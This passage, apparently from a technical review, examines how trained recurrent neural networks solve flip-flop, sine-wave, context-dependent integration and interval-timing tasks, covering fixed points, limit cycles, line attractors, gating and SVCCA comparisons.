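| Two units per bit, after Ceni and colleagues | 8 | 24 | 36 | 32 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 125 |
| Points found by Sussillo and Barak | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

In the design with two units per bit, only the stable points and the saddles with one unstable direction take part in switching, and the other fixed points are by-products. The same theorem also implies that eight attractors need at least seven other fixed points, so a network could have as few as 15 in total. The number could therefore vary widely, yet more than 90% of the 2019 networks had the same one, which makes the result less trivial than the reviewer feared.

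The memories do not have to be fixed points either. Write $b$ for one of the eight settings of the three bits. The task requires eight separate sets of states $M_b$ with the following properties:

- While there is no input, a state in $M_b$ stays in $M_b$.
- The readout of every state in $M_b$ is close to $b$.
- A pulse moves every state in $M_b$ into the set for the updated bits.

The state can move around inside its set, and the memory never has to last longer than the 100-step trial. Only about 8% of the gaps between pulses on a channel are longer than 50 steps. A memory that faded within 20 steps would cause many errors, but one that drifted noticeably only after several hundred steps would cause almost none.

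We can easily build a memory without a stable fixed point. We add a second unit to the one-bit unit, with a recurrent weight of −2, a readout weight of 0 and no connection to the first. The second unit's only fixed point, at 0, is unstable, and the unit ends up alternating between +0.96 and −0.96. The pair stores the bit exactly as well as the first unit did alone, but each memory is now a cycle of two states. If we add one such alternating unit to the ideal three-bit network, it still has 27 fixed points, all unstable.

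Training can produce memories of this kind. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks trained on a related flip-flop task, in which one input resets the stored value. After a reset, the state could be a fixed point or a sustained oscillation. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved a trained three-bit network through weight space until its eight fixed points disappeared, though it still held the memories in eight separate regions. The task therefore does not require eight stable fixed points, so their frequent appearance is evidence about training.

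### A sine wave from an unstable fixed point

In the second task the network has to keep moving. A constant input $x$ between 0 and 1 sets the frequency

$$\omega = 0.04x + 0.01$$

in cycles per time step, and the target output is $\sin(2\pi\omega t)$. For $x = 0.5$ the frequency is 0.03 cycles per step. The wave advances by $0.03 \times 360 = 10.8$ degrees at each step, takes 33⅓ steps to complete a cycle, and completes 15 cycles in the 500 steps of a trial. The slowest wave advances by 3.6 degrees per step and the fastest by 18.

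In the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained, the hidden state traced a rough circle for each frequency, and a third dimension separated the circles. SVCCA again showed systematic differences between architectures and between activation functions.

The activation function alone can cause such a difference. Suppose every unit receives a sine wave, with the phases spread evenly over the population. A ReLU unit passes only the positive half of its wave. About 84% of the variance of this half-wave is at the original frequency and 15% is at twice that frequency. A tanh unit driven far into saturation flattens the peaks and troughs, which adds a component at three times the original frequency but none at twice. Each frequency contributes two components to the population's activity, a sine and a cosine. If SVCCA keeps four components from each network, two match perfectly and two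 do not match at all, so the similarity is 0.5. Yet the activity of both networks goes around a loop once per cycle, and both produce the same output.

Inside each circle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a single fixed point. It exists only while the network receives that particular input, and it moves when the input changes. Its Jacobian has one pair of complex eigenvalues with a magnitude slightly above 1:

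$$\lambda = \rho\, e^{\pm i\theta}$$

At each step, a small displacement in the corresponding plane turns by the angle $\theta$ and grows by the factor $\rho$. For $x = 0.5$, $\theta$ should be close to 10.8 degrees. If $\rho$ were 1.02, the eigenvalues would be about $1.002 \pm 0.191i$, and a displacement would almost double with each full turn.

A linear system would go on spiralling outwards forever. In the network, the curvature of the update rule stops the growth. We can write a simple model of this with a radius $r$ and a phase $\varphi$:

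$$r_t = r_{t-1}\left[1 + 0.02\,(1 - r_{t-1}^2)\right], \qquad \varphi_t = \varphi_{t-1} + 10.8^\circ$$

Near the centre, the radius grows by 2% per step. At $r = 1$ the growth is zero, so the state stays on a limit cycle. Small deviations from the cycle shrink by 4% per step.

The linearization at the centre predicts the frequency well, which is a little surprising because the state spends the trial far from the centre. Sussillo and Barak had found the same thing in a 200-unit network trained on 51 frequencies. All 51 central fixed points had exactly two unstable directions, and the frequency of the linearized system closely matched the target. They also found that the linear term of the approximation was at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories.

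The match in the 2019 networks was good but not exact. Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged the linearized frequency over the networks of each architecture and each activation function, and found small, systematic differences. These are unlikely to be errors in the output, because all the networks had low error. If the output for $x = 0.5$ advanced by only 10.3 degrees per step, it would be 250 degrees behind the target by the end of the trial.

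A better explanation is that the speed of rotation changes between the centre and the cycle. If the phase in the model advances by $10.3^\circ + 0.5^\circ\, r^2$ per step, the linearized frequency at the centre corresponds to 10.3 degrees, but on the cycle, where $r = 1$, the phase advances by the correct 10.8. Maheswaranathan and colleagues similarly concluded that architectures differ in how much the nonlinear terms contribute to the solution. Their comparison leaves out the ReLU LSTMs.

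### One fixed point per frequency

A reviewer of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' study asked whether there was always exactly one fixed point per input, and objected that "the key feature here is the limit cycle, not the fixed point". The reviewer also argued that if there was always one per condition, the task's structure would very likely give every network the same topology.

In a vanilla RNN, UGRNN or GRU with tanh, the update rule maps any state whose units all lie between −1 and 1 to another such state. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one state unchanged. These networks therefore have at least one fixed point for every constant input, even before training.

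For this task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared graphs that join nearest-neighbour fixed points. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the single fixed point moves continuously, so the points for successive frequencies lie in order along a curve. Unless the curve bends back close to itself or the spacing is very uneven, neighbours on the graph are neighbouring frequencies. An untrained network with weak recurrent weights would usually produce much the same graph, so the absence of clusters in the plot for the sine task is almost no evidence that the networks learned the same solution.

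The linearized dynamics are much better evidence because the task does not determine them. While the input is constant, the current state determines all later outputs, so points in the target sequence that continue differently need different states. For $x = 0.5$, the target sequence repeats after 100 steps (three full cycles), so a network that produces it exactly needs at least 100 distinct states. Beyond that, the task only requires the readout of those states to follow the sine wave.

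The fixed point in the middle could, for example, be stable. Change the rule for the radius in the model to

$$r_t = r_{t-1}\left[1 - 0.02\,(1 - r_{t-1}^2)(1 - 4r_{t-1}^2)\right]$$

The limit cycle at $r = 1$ is still stable, but the radius now shrinks near the centre. An unstable ring at $r = 0.5$ separates the states that spiral in from those that go out to the cycle. As long as the network starts each trial on the cycle, its output is the same as before. The task doesn't require a limit cycle, because a purely linear rotation with $\rho = 0.9999$ would lose only about 5% of its amplitude over the task's 500 steps.

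The number of fixed points can also vary. For the four slowest frequencies, Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the circle. Because these alternatives exist, it is informative that the 2019 networks developed a slightly unstable spiral at about the right frequency, with or without gates.

But this finding concerns the centre of the circle, and the reviewer was right that the limit cycle produces the output. Two networks with identical linearizations at the centre can have limit cycles that differ in stability. If we replace $r_{t-1}^2$ by $r_{t-1}^8$ in the first version of the model, the radius still grows by 2% per step near the centre and the cycle is still at $r = 1$, but an error in the radius shrinks by 16% per step instead of 4%. The second network would therefore produce a much steadier wave under noise. Detecting such a difference would require pushing each trained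 network off its cycle and measuring how quickly it returns.

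## Context-dependent integration: the same line attractor in one dimension or many

In the third task of the 2019 study, a network reports the running sum of one of two noisy streams, so it must store a quantity that can take any value. Two context inputs, one on and the other off for the whole trial, indicate which stream to sum. The values in a stream have a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After a 30-step trial with a mean of 0.5, the sum is therefore near 15, with a standard deviation of about 5.5.

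The task comes from Mante, Sussillo and colleagues' *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). They trained macaque monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a field of dots, recorded from the prefrontal cortex, and trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. In the network they found an approximate line attractor. Evidence for one choice moved the state one way along the line, and evidence for the other moved it back. The monkeys only had to pick one of two answers, whereas the 2019 networks had to report the total at every step.

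A network can do this task without a line attractor. Oscillating networks can do it, and so can a chain of 30 units in which the first copies the current input and each of the others copies the previous value of the unit before it. The chain holds the last 30 inputs, and a readout that adds up all the units gives the exact running sum. Every eigenvalue of this network is 0, and its only fixed point is the state with all units at 0. The 2019 networks had at least 64 units, enough for such a chain, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors for every architecture and both activation functions. That is better evidence of a shared solution than the single fixed point in the sine wave task, which most of those networks were bound to have.

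### How a linear mode adds up its inputs

Near a fixed point, write $\delta_t$ for the displacement of the hidden state and $b$ for the direction in which a relevant input of size 1 pushes it. The linearized dynamics are

$$\delta_t = J\,\delta_{t-1} + b\,x_t$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ has a right eigenvector $r$, with $Jr = \lambda r$, and a left eigenvector $\ell$, with $\ell^{\top} J = \lambda \ell^{\top}$. We can scale them so that $\ell^{\top} r = 1$. The three together are a mode. Multiplying the equation by $\ell^{\top}$ gives the amount $a_t = \ell^{\top}\delta_t$ that the mode holds:

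$$a_t = \lambda\, a_{t-1} + (\ell^{\top} b)\, x_t$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\ell^{\top} b = 1$, this is a running sum. The left eigenvector determines how much of an input enters the sum, and the network stores the sum as a displacement along the right eigenvector. The two can point in different directions, as in this network of two linear units:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

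When an input pushes the state to (0.5, 0.5), the state moves through (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125) towards (1, 0), where it stays, so the network adds up inputs of this kind. An input that pushes the state to (0.5, −0.5) has $\ell^{\top} b = 0$, so the state decays through (0.25, −0.25) and (0.125, −0.125) towards (0, 0) and the input has no lasting effect.

Changing the upper right entry of $J$ from 0.5 to −0.5 turns $\ell$ into (1, −1). The network now ignores the first input and adds up the second, storing the result along the same line as before. A trained network's weights stay the same across contexts, but its Jacobian can change because the context input moves the state to a region where the units have different slopes.

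*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* calls this "selection vector modulation", because the left eigenvector selects the input. In the alternative, input modulation, the left eigenvector stays the same and context changes the direction of the input. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted both kinds of model to recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as the one in which it changed the inputs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the linearized dynamics in a single context and followed only the relevant input, so their integration results give little evidence about how each architecture ignores the other stream.

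The eigenvalue has to be very close to 1. After 30 steps, a mode retains $\lambda^{30}$ of what it held at the start:

| Eigenvalue | Left of an input after 30 steps | Total after 30 inputs of 1 (correct: 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 26.0 |
| 0.999 | 97% | 29.6 |
| 1.01 | 135% | 34.8 |

A larger readout weight can't repair the leak. If the eigenvalue is 0.99, multiplying the output by 1.15 corrects the last total in the table but makes the first one 15% too high.

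### One mode in vanilla networks, many in gated ones

A network can also share the work among several modes. If $w$ is the readout vector, a single relevant input of size 1 changes the output $k$ steps later by

$$\sum_a (w^{\top} r_a)\, \lambda_a^{k}\, (\ell_a^{\top} b)$$

where the sum runs over all the modes. For good integration this total has to stay near 1, but the task does not determine how many modes contribute to it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the response from the linearization around each fixed point on the line and averaged the results. They then set the eigenvalues to 0 one at a time, starting with the smallest, and recomputed the response.

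Suppose network A integrates with one mode, while network B has ten modes with eigenvalues near 1 that each contribute 0.1 to the response. Removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues first changes neither network's response until only ten modes remain. B's response then falls by 0.1 with each removal, while A's stays at 1 until its last mode is removed. In the 2019 study, the vanilla networks behaved like A, with a single eigenvalue of 1, much as Mante and colleagues had found. The UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs behaved more like B, with many more eigenvalues near 1, and needed many modes to reproduce the full response.

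The full linearized response also differed somewhat from 1, by an amount that varied with the architecture. All the networks had low error, so the nonlinear terms presumably made up the difference, as they seem to have done for the frequencies in the sine wave task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that all the networks use "essentially the same integration strategy" and differ in the number of modes. This is reasonable if the strategy is to hold a sum in slow linear modes. But the eigenvalues differed systematically between vanilla and gated networks on this task, which fits less well with the abstract's claim that linearized dynamics often appear universal.

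The difference also affects whether a gated network has a line attractor, because a state pushed off a line attractor should return to it. If an eigenvalue across the line is 0.98, half of the displacement remains after 34 steps, by which time the trial has ended. Over 30 steps, such a network is closer to having a slow plane, or a slow region with more dimensions. The numerical search would still tend to find a line, because it starts from states that the network visits, which lie near the line.

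The number of modes can be misleading, though, because it can depend on which eigenvectors one chooses. When several eigenvalues are exactly equal and each has its own eigenvector, every combination of those eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. If network B's ten eigenvalues were all 0.999, one could choose the eigenvectors so that a single mode received the whole input, and the count would drop from ten to one. Small differences between the eigenvalues remove this choice, but a tiny change in the weights can then change the eigenvectors completely. A more robust test would push the state in many directions and count how many displacements survive for 30 steps. A vanilla network with one slow mode would retain only one component of each push, while a gated network could retain many. It might even retain the sum of the irrelevant stream in directions the readout ignores.

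### Why gates put eigenvalues near 1

Differentiating the GRU's update rule with respect to the old state $h_{t-1}$ gives

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(u) + \mathrm{diag}(1-u)\,C + \mathrm{diag}(h-c)\,U$$

Here $u$ is the update gate, $c$ is the candidate state, and $C$ and $U$ contain the slopes of the candidate and of the gate. At a fixed point with $u < 1$, the candidate equals the old state, so the last term vanishes. If every gate has the same value $u$, each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $C$ becomes an eigenvalue

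$$\lambda = u + (1-u)\,\mu$$

of the network. With $u = 0.95$, a $\mu$ of 0 becomes 0.95 and a $\mu$ of 0.3 becomes 0.965. In a vanilla RNN, where $J$ is simply the matrix of slopes, a mode with eigenvalue 0.3 loses 99% of its content in four steps. In this GRU the corresponding mode still has 34% after 30 steps. As $u$ approaches 1, the Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

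The gate makes it easier to get an eigenvalue close to 1, although $\lambda = 1$ still requires $\mu = 1$. If training only reaches $\mu = 0.9$, the GRU's eigenvalue is 0.995 and the mode retains 86% of its initial value over the trial, against 4% in the vanilla RNN. But the factor $1-u$ also shrinks every input that enters through the candidate, so the input weights have to be about 20 times larger.

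Weight regularization probably widens the gap between the architectures. The L2 penalty drives unneeded eigenvalues to 0 in a vanilla RNN, but to the gate's resting value in a GRU. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' equations also add a constant to the biases of the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate, a common way to help networks retain their state early in training. With no other input, a constant of 1 sets the gate to 0.73 and a constant of 3 sets it to 0.95. A gated network may therefore begin training with slow modes that a vanilla network would have to learn.

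Slow modes do appear in untrained gated networks. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) uses random matrix theory to calculate the eigenvalues of large GRUs and LSTMs with random weights. When the weights into the GRU's update gate are large, each gate is almost fully open or fully shut. A unit whose gate is at 1 copies its own value from step to step and contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Without a bias, half the units do this. The LSTM's forget gate has a similar effect. Can and colleagues also found that strong gating could bring some of the GRU's unstable fixed points very close to the border of stability, and connected this to the line attractors in the 2019 study's trained networks.

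In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020), the same researchers, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, showed that a random gated network can integrate. They applied an input for 10 time units to a continuous-time network whose units, left alone, forget in about 1 time unit. If the input pointed along a slow mode, the network accumulated it and held it long after the input stopped, while an input in another direction quickly faded. The effect did not depend on fine-tuning. In the limit of switch-like gates, with the other gate held constant, the network was on the border of stability for any gain of the activation function from 2 to about 6.2. With less extreme gates, the network is slightly unstable, so the memory eventually drifts.

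These calculations make the many-mode result much less surprising, but they concern random weights, and switch-like gates are only one way to get eigenvalues near 1. A trained GRU could have half its gates fully open, or all of them at 0.95. Comparing networks of different sizes is one way to investigate this. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) puts the number of slow modes in a network with nearly binary gates at about $N(1-\mu_\sigma)$, where $N$ is the number of units and $1-\mu_\sigma$ is the average fraction of gates that hold their units still. If that fraction is a half, a network of 64 units has 32 slow modes and one of 256 has 128. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks of both sizes, so their mode counts would show whether the number grows in proportion to network size.

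For networks without gates, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how a single slow mode can arise during training. They trained linear networks to integrate white noise with a leak, so that the correct response to a brief input decays as $e^{-c_\star t}$. When the initial weights are small, the input and readout vectors first grow towards a common direction. The recurrent weights then grow along this direction only, and one eigenvalue separates from the rest. From then on the network's response is approximately $u^2 e^{-ct}$, where $u$ is now the strength of the input and readout weights and $c$ the leak of the single mode, and the error is

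$$\int_0^{\infty} \left(u^2 e^{-ct} - e^{-c_\star t}\right)^2 dt$$

This is 0 at $u = 1$ and $c = c_\star$. Even in a network of 250 units, training adjusts two numbers and produces a slightly leaky line attractor.

The result depends on the small initial weights. Bordelon and colleagues describe a different regime in networks with large initial weights, where training changes the response but barely changes the recurrent dynamics. A network in that regime would have to build its response from the many modes it started with. So the one-mode solution may result as much from the initial weights and the L2 penalty as from the absence of gates. The 2019 study did not vary the scale of the initial weights separately.

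### Fixed points that differ by activation function

SVCCA grouped the networks by both architecture and activation function on this task, as on the other two. The graphs of the fixed points along the line attractor clustered by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. This clustering by activation function is the clearest exception to universality among the study's fixed-point graphs.

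It is unclear how much the clustering means. These graphs join nearest neighbours, so they could form two clusters even if tanh and ReLU networks only spread their slow points differently along similar lines.

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that the fixed points of tanh networks formed a cluster well away from those of ReLU and sigmoid networks, a difference that spacing alone would not explain. Their version of the task requires a left or right choice instead of a running sum. They trained ungated networks with each of the three unit types, with and without a rule that makes each unit purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. They trained 100 networks for each of these six designs and used the best 50 in the main analysis. To find the fixed points, they held the sensory inputs constant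 at 50 combinations of context and evidence, whereas the 2019 study had set those inputs to 0.

That comparison measured distances between aligned fixed points, so it too concerned geometry more than topology. But Tolmachev and Engel went on to fit a small recurrent network, a "latent circuit", to each of the ten best networks of every design. The fits accounted for 71% to 92% of the variance in the dynamics and at least 95% of the variance in the target output. They revealed two ways of ignoring a stimulus:

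- **ReLU and sigmoid:** the context inhibits the nodes that receive the irrelevant stimulus, which silences them.
- **tanh:** the context drives those nodes up to the flat top of the tanh curve, where a stimulus hardly changes their activity. It drives the relevant nodes to the flat bottom, and a positive stimulus lifts them back onto the steep part.

The two mechanisms are nearly equivalent for small irrelevant inputs, because the nodes have a slope near 0 in both, but they differ for large ones. A strong enough stimulus can overcome the inhibition in the ReLU network. When Tolmachev and Engel raised the stimuli above the training range, the irrelevant stimulus began to affect that network's choices. In the tanh circuit, a stronger positive stimulus should only push the irrelevant nodes further into saturation. The activation function can therefore change how a network selects its input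 and how it behaves in new conditions. It is unknown whether the same holds for gated networks that report a running sum.

### Untrained networks as a control

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also fed the integration task's inputs to trained and untrained vanilla RNNs and compared their hidden states with SVCCA. In one example, a trained tanh network was less similar to a trained ReLU network than to either an untrained tanh network or an untrained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. By this measure, the activation function affected similarity more than whether the network could do the task.

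Two single units show how a network that can't integrate can get a high SVCCA similarity to one that can. The first unit holds the exact running sum of its inputs. The second halves its state at every step before adding the new input, so it loses 99.9% of an input within ten steps and is useless for the task. With one unit on each side, the SVCCA similarity is the correlation between their states over the trial. If the test inputs are constant within each trial and spread evenly around 0, the correlation is 0.89, because both units respond more strongly to larger inputs. If the inputs are pure noise with a mean of 0, it drops to 0.43. Adding a unit that copies the context input to each network raises the average from 0.43 to 0.71 if SVCCA keeps both components, because the two copies match perfectly.

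An untrained network passes its inputs through random weights, so its states contain information about the inputs and the context. Much of the similarity SVCCA detects could come from this shared input. Consistent with this, Tolmachev and Engel found in their controls that the activity of tanh networks differed from that of ReLU and sigmoid networks even when the weights were random, and that training amplified the difference. But the fixed points of random networks hardly differed between designs. This suggests that the clusters of fixed points in their trained networks result from training, while the activation function alone explains part of the clustering in activity.

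A high SVCCA score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same way, unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network of the same architecture. If a trained GRU matches neural recordings from a monkey with a score of 0.8 and an untrained one reaches 0.75, training accounts for only 0.05 of the match. The untrained baseline may be particularly high for gated networks, since their slow modes can accumulate inputs before any training.

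## Timing and comparison tasks: networks that reach different solutions

On the three tasks in the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, most networks had much the same arrangement of fixed points. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak chose other tasks for *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) and found several distinct solutions to each, even among networks with the same architecture and training settings. They called their results "superficially opposite" to the 2019 findings. They thought the difference probably came from the choice of tasks and from testing the networks on inputs outside the training range.

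### Two units and one deadline

Turner and colleagues began with a network small enough for them to survey most of its solutions. It has two tanh units and four recurrent weights, collected in a matrix $W$, and its state follows

$$\dot{x} = -x + W\tanh(x)$$

Every run starts at the state (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. Only the state at that time counts towards the error. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks from random starting weights and picked three that reach the target in different ways. The first has a stable fixed point near the target and stays there. The second moves on a limit cycle that passes near the target. The third passes through the target and then decays to zero.

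They also analysed a linear version, $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, that has to reach the target after two steps. It is simple enough to show how such different solutions can fit one task. Among its exact solutions is the family

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & -a^2 \\ 1 & 1-a \end{pmatrix}$$

For every value of $a$, the state moves from (1, 0) to ($a$, 1) and then to (0, 1), so the error is always zero. But $a$ determines what happens next:

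| $a$ | Magnitude of the eigenvalues | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | stays at (0, 1) |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | spirals in to zero |
| 1 | 1 | returns to (0, 1) every six steps |
| 1.44 | 1.2 | spirals outwards |

As $a$ rises past 1, the fixed point at zero changes from stable to unstable. A qualitative change like this at a critical parameter value is called a bifurcation. The error is zero on both sides of the bifurcation, so minimizing it does not favor either one.

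Reversing the sign of all four weights gives an exact solution outside this family, which travels through ($-a$, −1) instead. Changing one solution gradually into the other would take the weight from the first unit to the second through 0. At that point the second unit would stay at 0, and the squared error would be at least 1. Once gradient descent with small steps has brought the error below 1, it therefore cannot change the sign of this weight.

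Turner and colleagues found both situations in the tanh network. A plane through their three examples in the four-dimensional space of weights accounted for 94% of the variance among all the solutions, compared with 95% for the best possible plane. On this plane, some solutions lay along one continuous band with a bifurcation partway, and others lay on separate islands. Which kind of solution a network reached therefore depended largely on its starting weights. It also depended on the activation function. With ReLU units, no network ended on a limit cycle, and in some the state grew without limit.

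This example is rather extreme, since the task specifies only what the network must do at one moment. Tasks that neuroscientists give to animals specify more of the behavior.

### Two ways to time an interval

Turner and colleagues next used three tasks from the neuroscience literature. In all of them the correct output is 0 except during one short pulse near the end of the trial:

- **Interval reproduction:** a Ready pulse and a Set pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to produce a Go pulse after the same interval has passed again.
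- **Interval discrimination:** one interval runs from the start of the trial to a first pulse, and a second interval runs from there to another pulse. Each lasts 10 to 30 steps, and the network has to report which was longer.
- **Delayed discrimination:** two pulses with heights between 2 and 10 arrive up to 24 steps apart, and the network has to report which was higher.

They trained 400 vanilla tanh networks on each task, with 20, 30, 40 or 50 units and otherwise the same settings. Training stopped when the mean squared error reached $10^{-4}$, which is a strict threshold. A reproduction trial lasts 200 steps and the Go pulse lasts 5, so a pulse that came one step late on every trial would make two outputs wrong and give an error of 0.01, 100 times the threshold. Imprecise timing is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the networks.

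To reproduce an interval, a network has to time it twice, from Ready to Set and from Set to Go. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the state follows the same path both times, and the path works as a countdown. The Ready pulse puts the state at the start of this path, about 50 steps from the Go output. If the Set pulse arrives after 40 steps, 10 steps remain, and the pulse has to push the state back to where 40 remain. If it arrives after 30 steps, it has to push the state back from 20 remaining to 30. In a second example, the path between Ready and Set is almost circular, and the Set pulse moves the state to a different region, where it follows separate paths to the Go output.

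Both networks perform well in the trained range, and Turner and colleagues then tested longer intervals. When the Set pulse is very late, the first network's countdown runs out and it produces its Go pulse before Set has arrived. The second network avoids this error because its circular path leads into a limit cycle, where its state can circulate indefinitely. But the cycle should cause a different error. If one cycle takes 80 steps, the state after 110 steps is the same as after 30, so a Set pulse at step 110 would lead to a Go pulse about 30 steps later instead of 110. The second network also produces another output if a Set pulse comes after the Go pulse, a response that could not be predicted from its activity on ordinary trials.

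The interval discrimination task comes from Bi and Zhou's *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019). Their networks of 256 units also measured an interval by how far the state had moved along a stereotyped path. On a related task with a delay, the state then stayed near an approximate line attractor, and its position along the line stored the interval. Turner and colleagues again found more than one solution to the discrimination task. One example network used a single path for both intervals, while another used separate paths and oscillated. These two networks responded very differently to intervals outside the trained range, but the link between a network's paths and its errors was less clear than in the reproduction task.

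### Memory in slow points or in limit cycles

In delayed discrimination, the network has to remember the height of the first pulse. One example network has an approximate fixed point for each height, and another has a limit cycle for each height. Because the delay varied from trial to trial, the second pulse reached the limit-cycle network at an unpredictable phase of the cycle, so it had to compare the pulses correctly from every phase. It did so on the training set, but with higher pulses and longer delays than in training, the output itself started to oscillate.

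The split between fixed points and cycles is not peculiar to this task. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to remember one noisy stimulus and compare it with a second. They stopped each trial at the end of the memory period and let the network run on without input:

| Where the state went | Networks | Share |
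|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory | 703 | 46% |
| Drifted to a fixed point unrelated to the memory | 534 | 35% |
| Joined a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| Fixed point or limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

Networks in the second row keep the memory only while their state drifts along directions in which it moves slowly. When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, the networks with a fixed point for each memory were unaffected, while the drifting networks kept the memory for about twice the trained delay and then gradually lost it. Noise in the first stimulus easily pushed the fixed-point networks towards the wrong memory, but the drifting networks tolerated a lot of it. The better kind for an application may therefore depend on whether long delays or noisy stimuli are more likely.

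Unlike Turner and colleagues, Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the initial strength of the recurrent connections and of the feedback from the output. Strong feedback tended to produce a fixed point for each memory, while weak feedback produced only the other kinds of solution. The shares in the table therefore depend on the mix of settings they chose as well as on the task.

The learning rate matters too. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained over 35,000 vanilla networks to withhold a response until a delay was over. The networks either passed slowly through a region of slow points or went around a limit cycle. The two solutions looked alike during the trial, but afterwards the slow-point networks settled into a constant state while the limit-cycle networks repeated the sequence.

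Kurtkaya and colleagues used simplified models to calculate the highest learning rate at which training still works. If $T$ is the delay, this maximum falls roughly as $T^{-4}$ to $T^{-5}$ for slow points, but only as $T^{-2}$ to $T^{-3}$ for limit cycles. Doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At a fixed learning rate, longer delays should therefore make limit cycles more likely, and they did in the trained networks.

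The separately tuned learning rates in the 2019 study are a concern because the learning rate can change which mechanism a network learns.

### Reducing a network to a graph

Fixed points are of limited use for comparing timing networks, because a countdown takes place while the state is moving. Two networks could both have a single resting state and still time intervals in different ways. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that turns each network into a graph of how it responds to inputs and to the passage of time:

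1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state and record the trajectory.
2. Apply the task's input pulses at suitable points along it, and run on from each resulting state until the network nearly stops or starts to repeat itself.
3. Merge trajectories that converge.
4. Simplify the graph with a list of local rules, each of which replaces a structure of up to four nodes with a smaller one.

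In the finished graph, each node represents a region of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Each edge represents an input pulse or time passing without one. In the countdown network, the edge for the Set pulse leads from one node back to itself, because the pulse only moves the state along the path it is already on. In the network that waits on a limit cycle, one node leads back to itself as time passes.

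To decide whether two trajectories have converged, the algorithm compares the distance between two states with how fast each is moving:

$$\text{score}(h, h') = \frac{2\,\lVert h - h' \rVert}{q(h) + q(h')}$$

Here $q$ is the distance the state moves in its next step. Two states 0.02 apart that each move 0.1 per step have a score of 0.2 and could count as one trajectory. If they move only 0.001 per step, their score is 20 and they stay separate. This suits memory tasks, where two nearby slow points may store different values. But the user chooses the threshold, and a lower one gives more detailed graphs, so the number of solution types depends partly on that choice.

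The graphs also omit durations. A network that waits 30 steps and one that waits 40 can have the same graph, so Turner and colleagues concede that one cannot infer the logic of interval reproduction from it. The graphs don't include responses to every possible sequence of inputs either, because their number would grow exponentially. In the reproduction task, for example, the algorithm applied only one Ready pulse and one Set pulse per trial.

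Even so, a few graphs were enough to describe most of the networks:

| Task | Architecture | Most common types | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | vanilla RNN | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | vanilla RNN | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | vanilla RNN | 8 | 69% |
| Interval reproduction | GRU | 5 | 87% |
| Interval reproduction | LSTM | 5 | 87% |

Delayed discrimination has more kinds of input, so the algorithm could compress the task's graphs less, and small differences were more likely to remain. The lower share for this task therefore does not necessarily mean that its networks used a greater variety of methods.

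An experimenter cannot run an animal's brain for thousands of extra steps to build such a graph. Turner and colleagues tested whether they could predict the graph type from activity on ordinary trials instead. They measured features such as the curvature of the path between Ready and Set, trained a classifier on 90% of the networks, and predicted the graph types of the rest. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for delayed discrimination, 0.45 for interval discrimination and 0.61 for GRUs on interval reproduction. If guessing were right 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that about 62% of predictions were correct. Ordinary activity therefore predicts the type better than chance, but often not well enough to identify it.

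The classifier often confused the two most common types of vanilla network on interval reproduction. Their dynamics are similar during the trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. Turner and colleagues count networks as different if either their activity on trained trials or their responses to new ones differ qualitatively. Someone interested only in how the networks time the trained intervals would probably group these two types and count three major solutions instead of four.

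### Types shared between architectures

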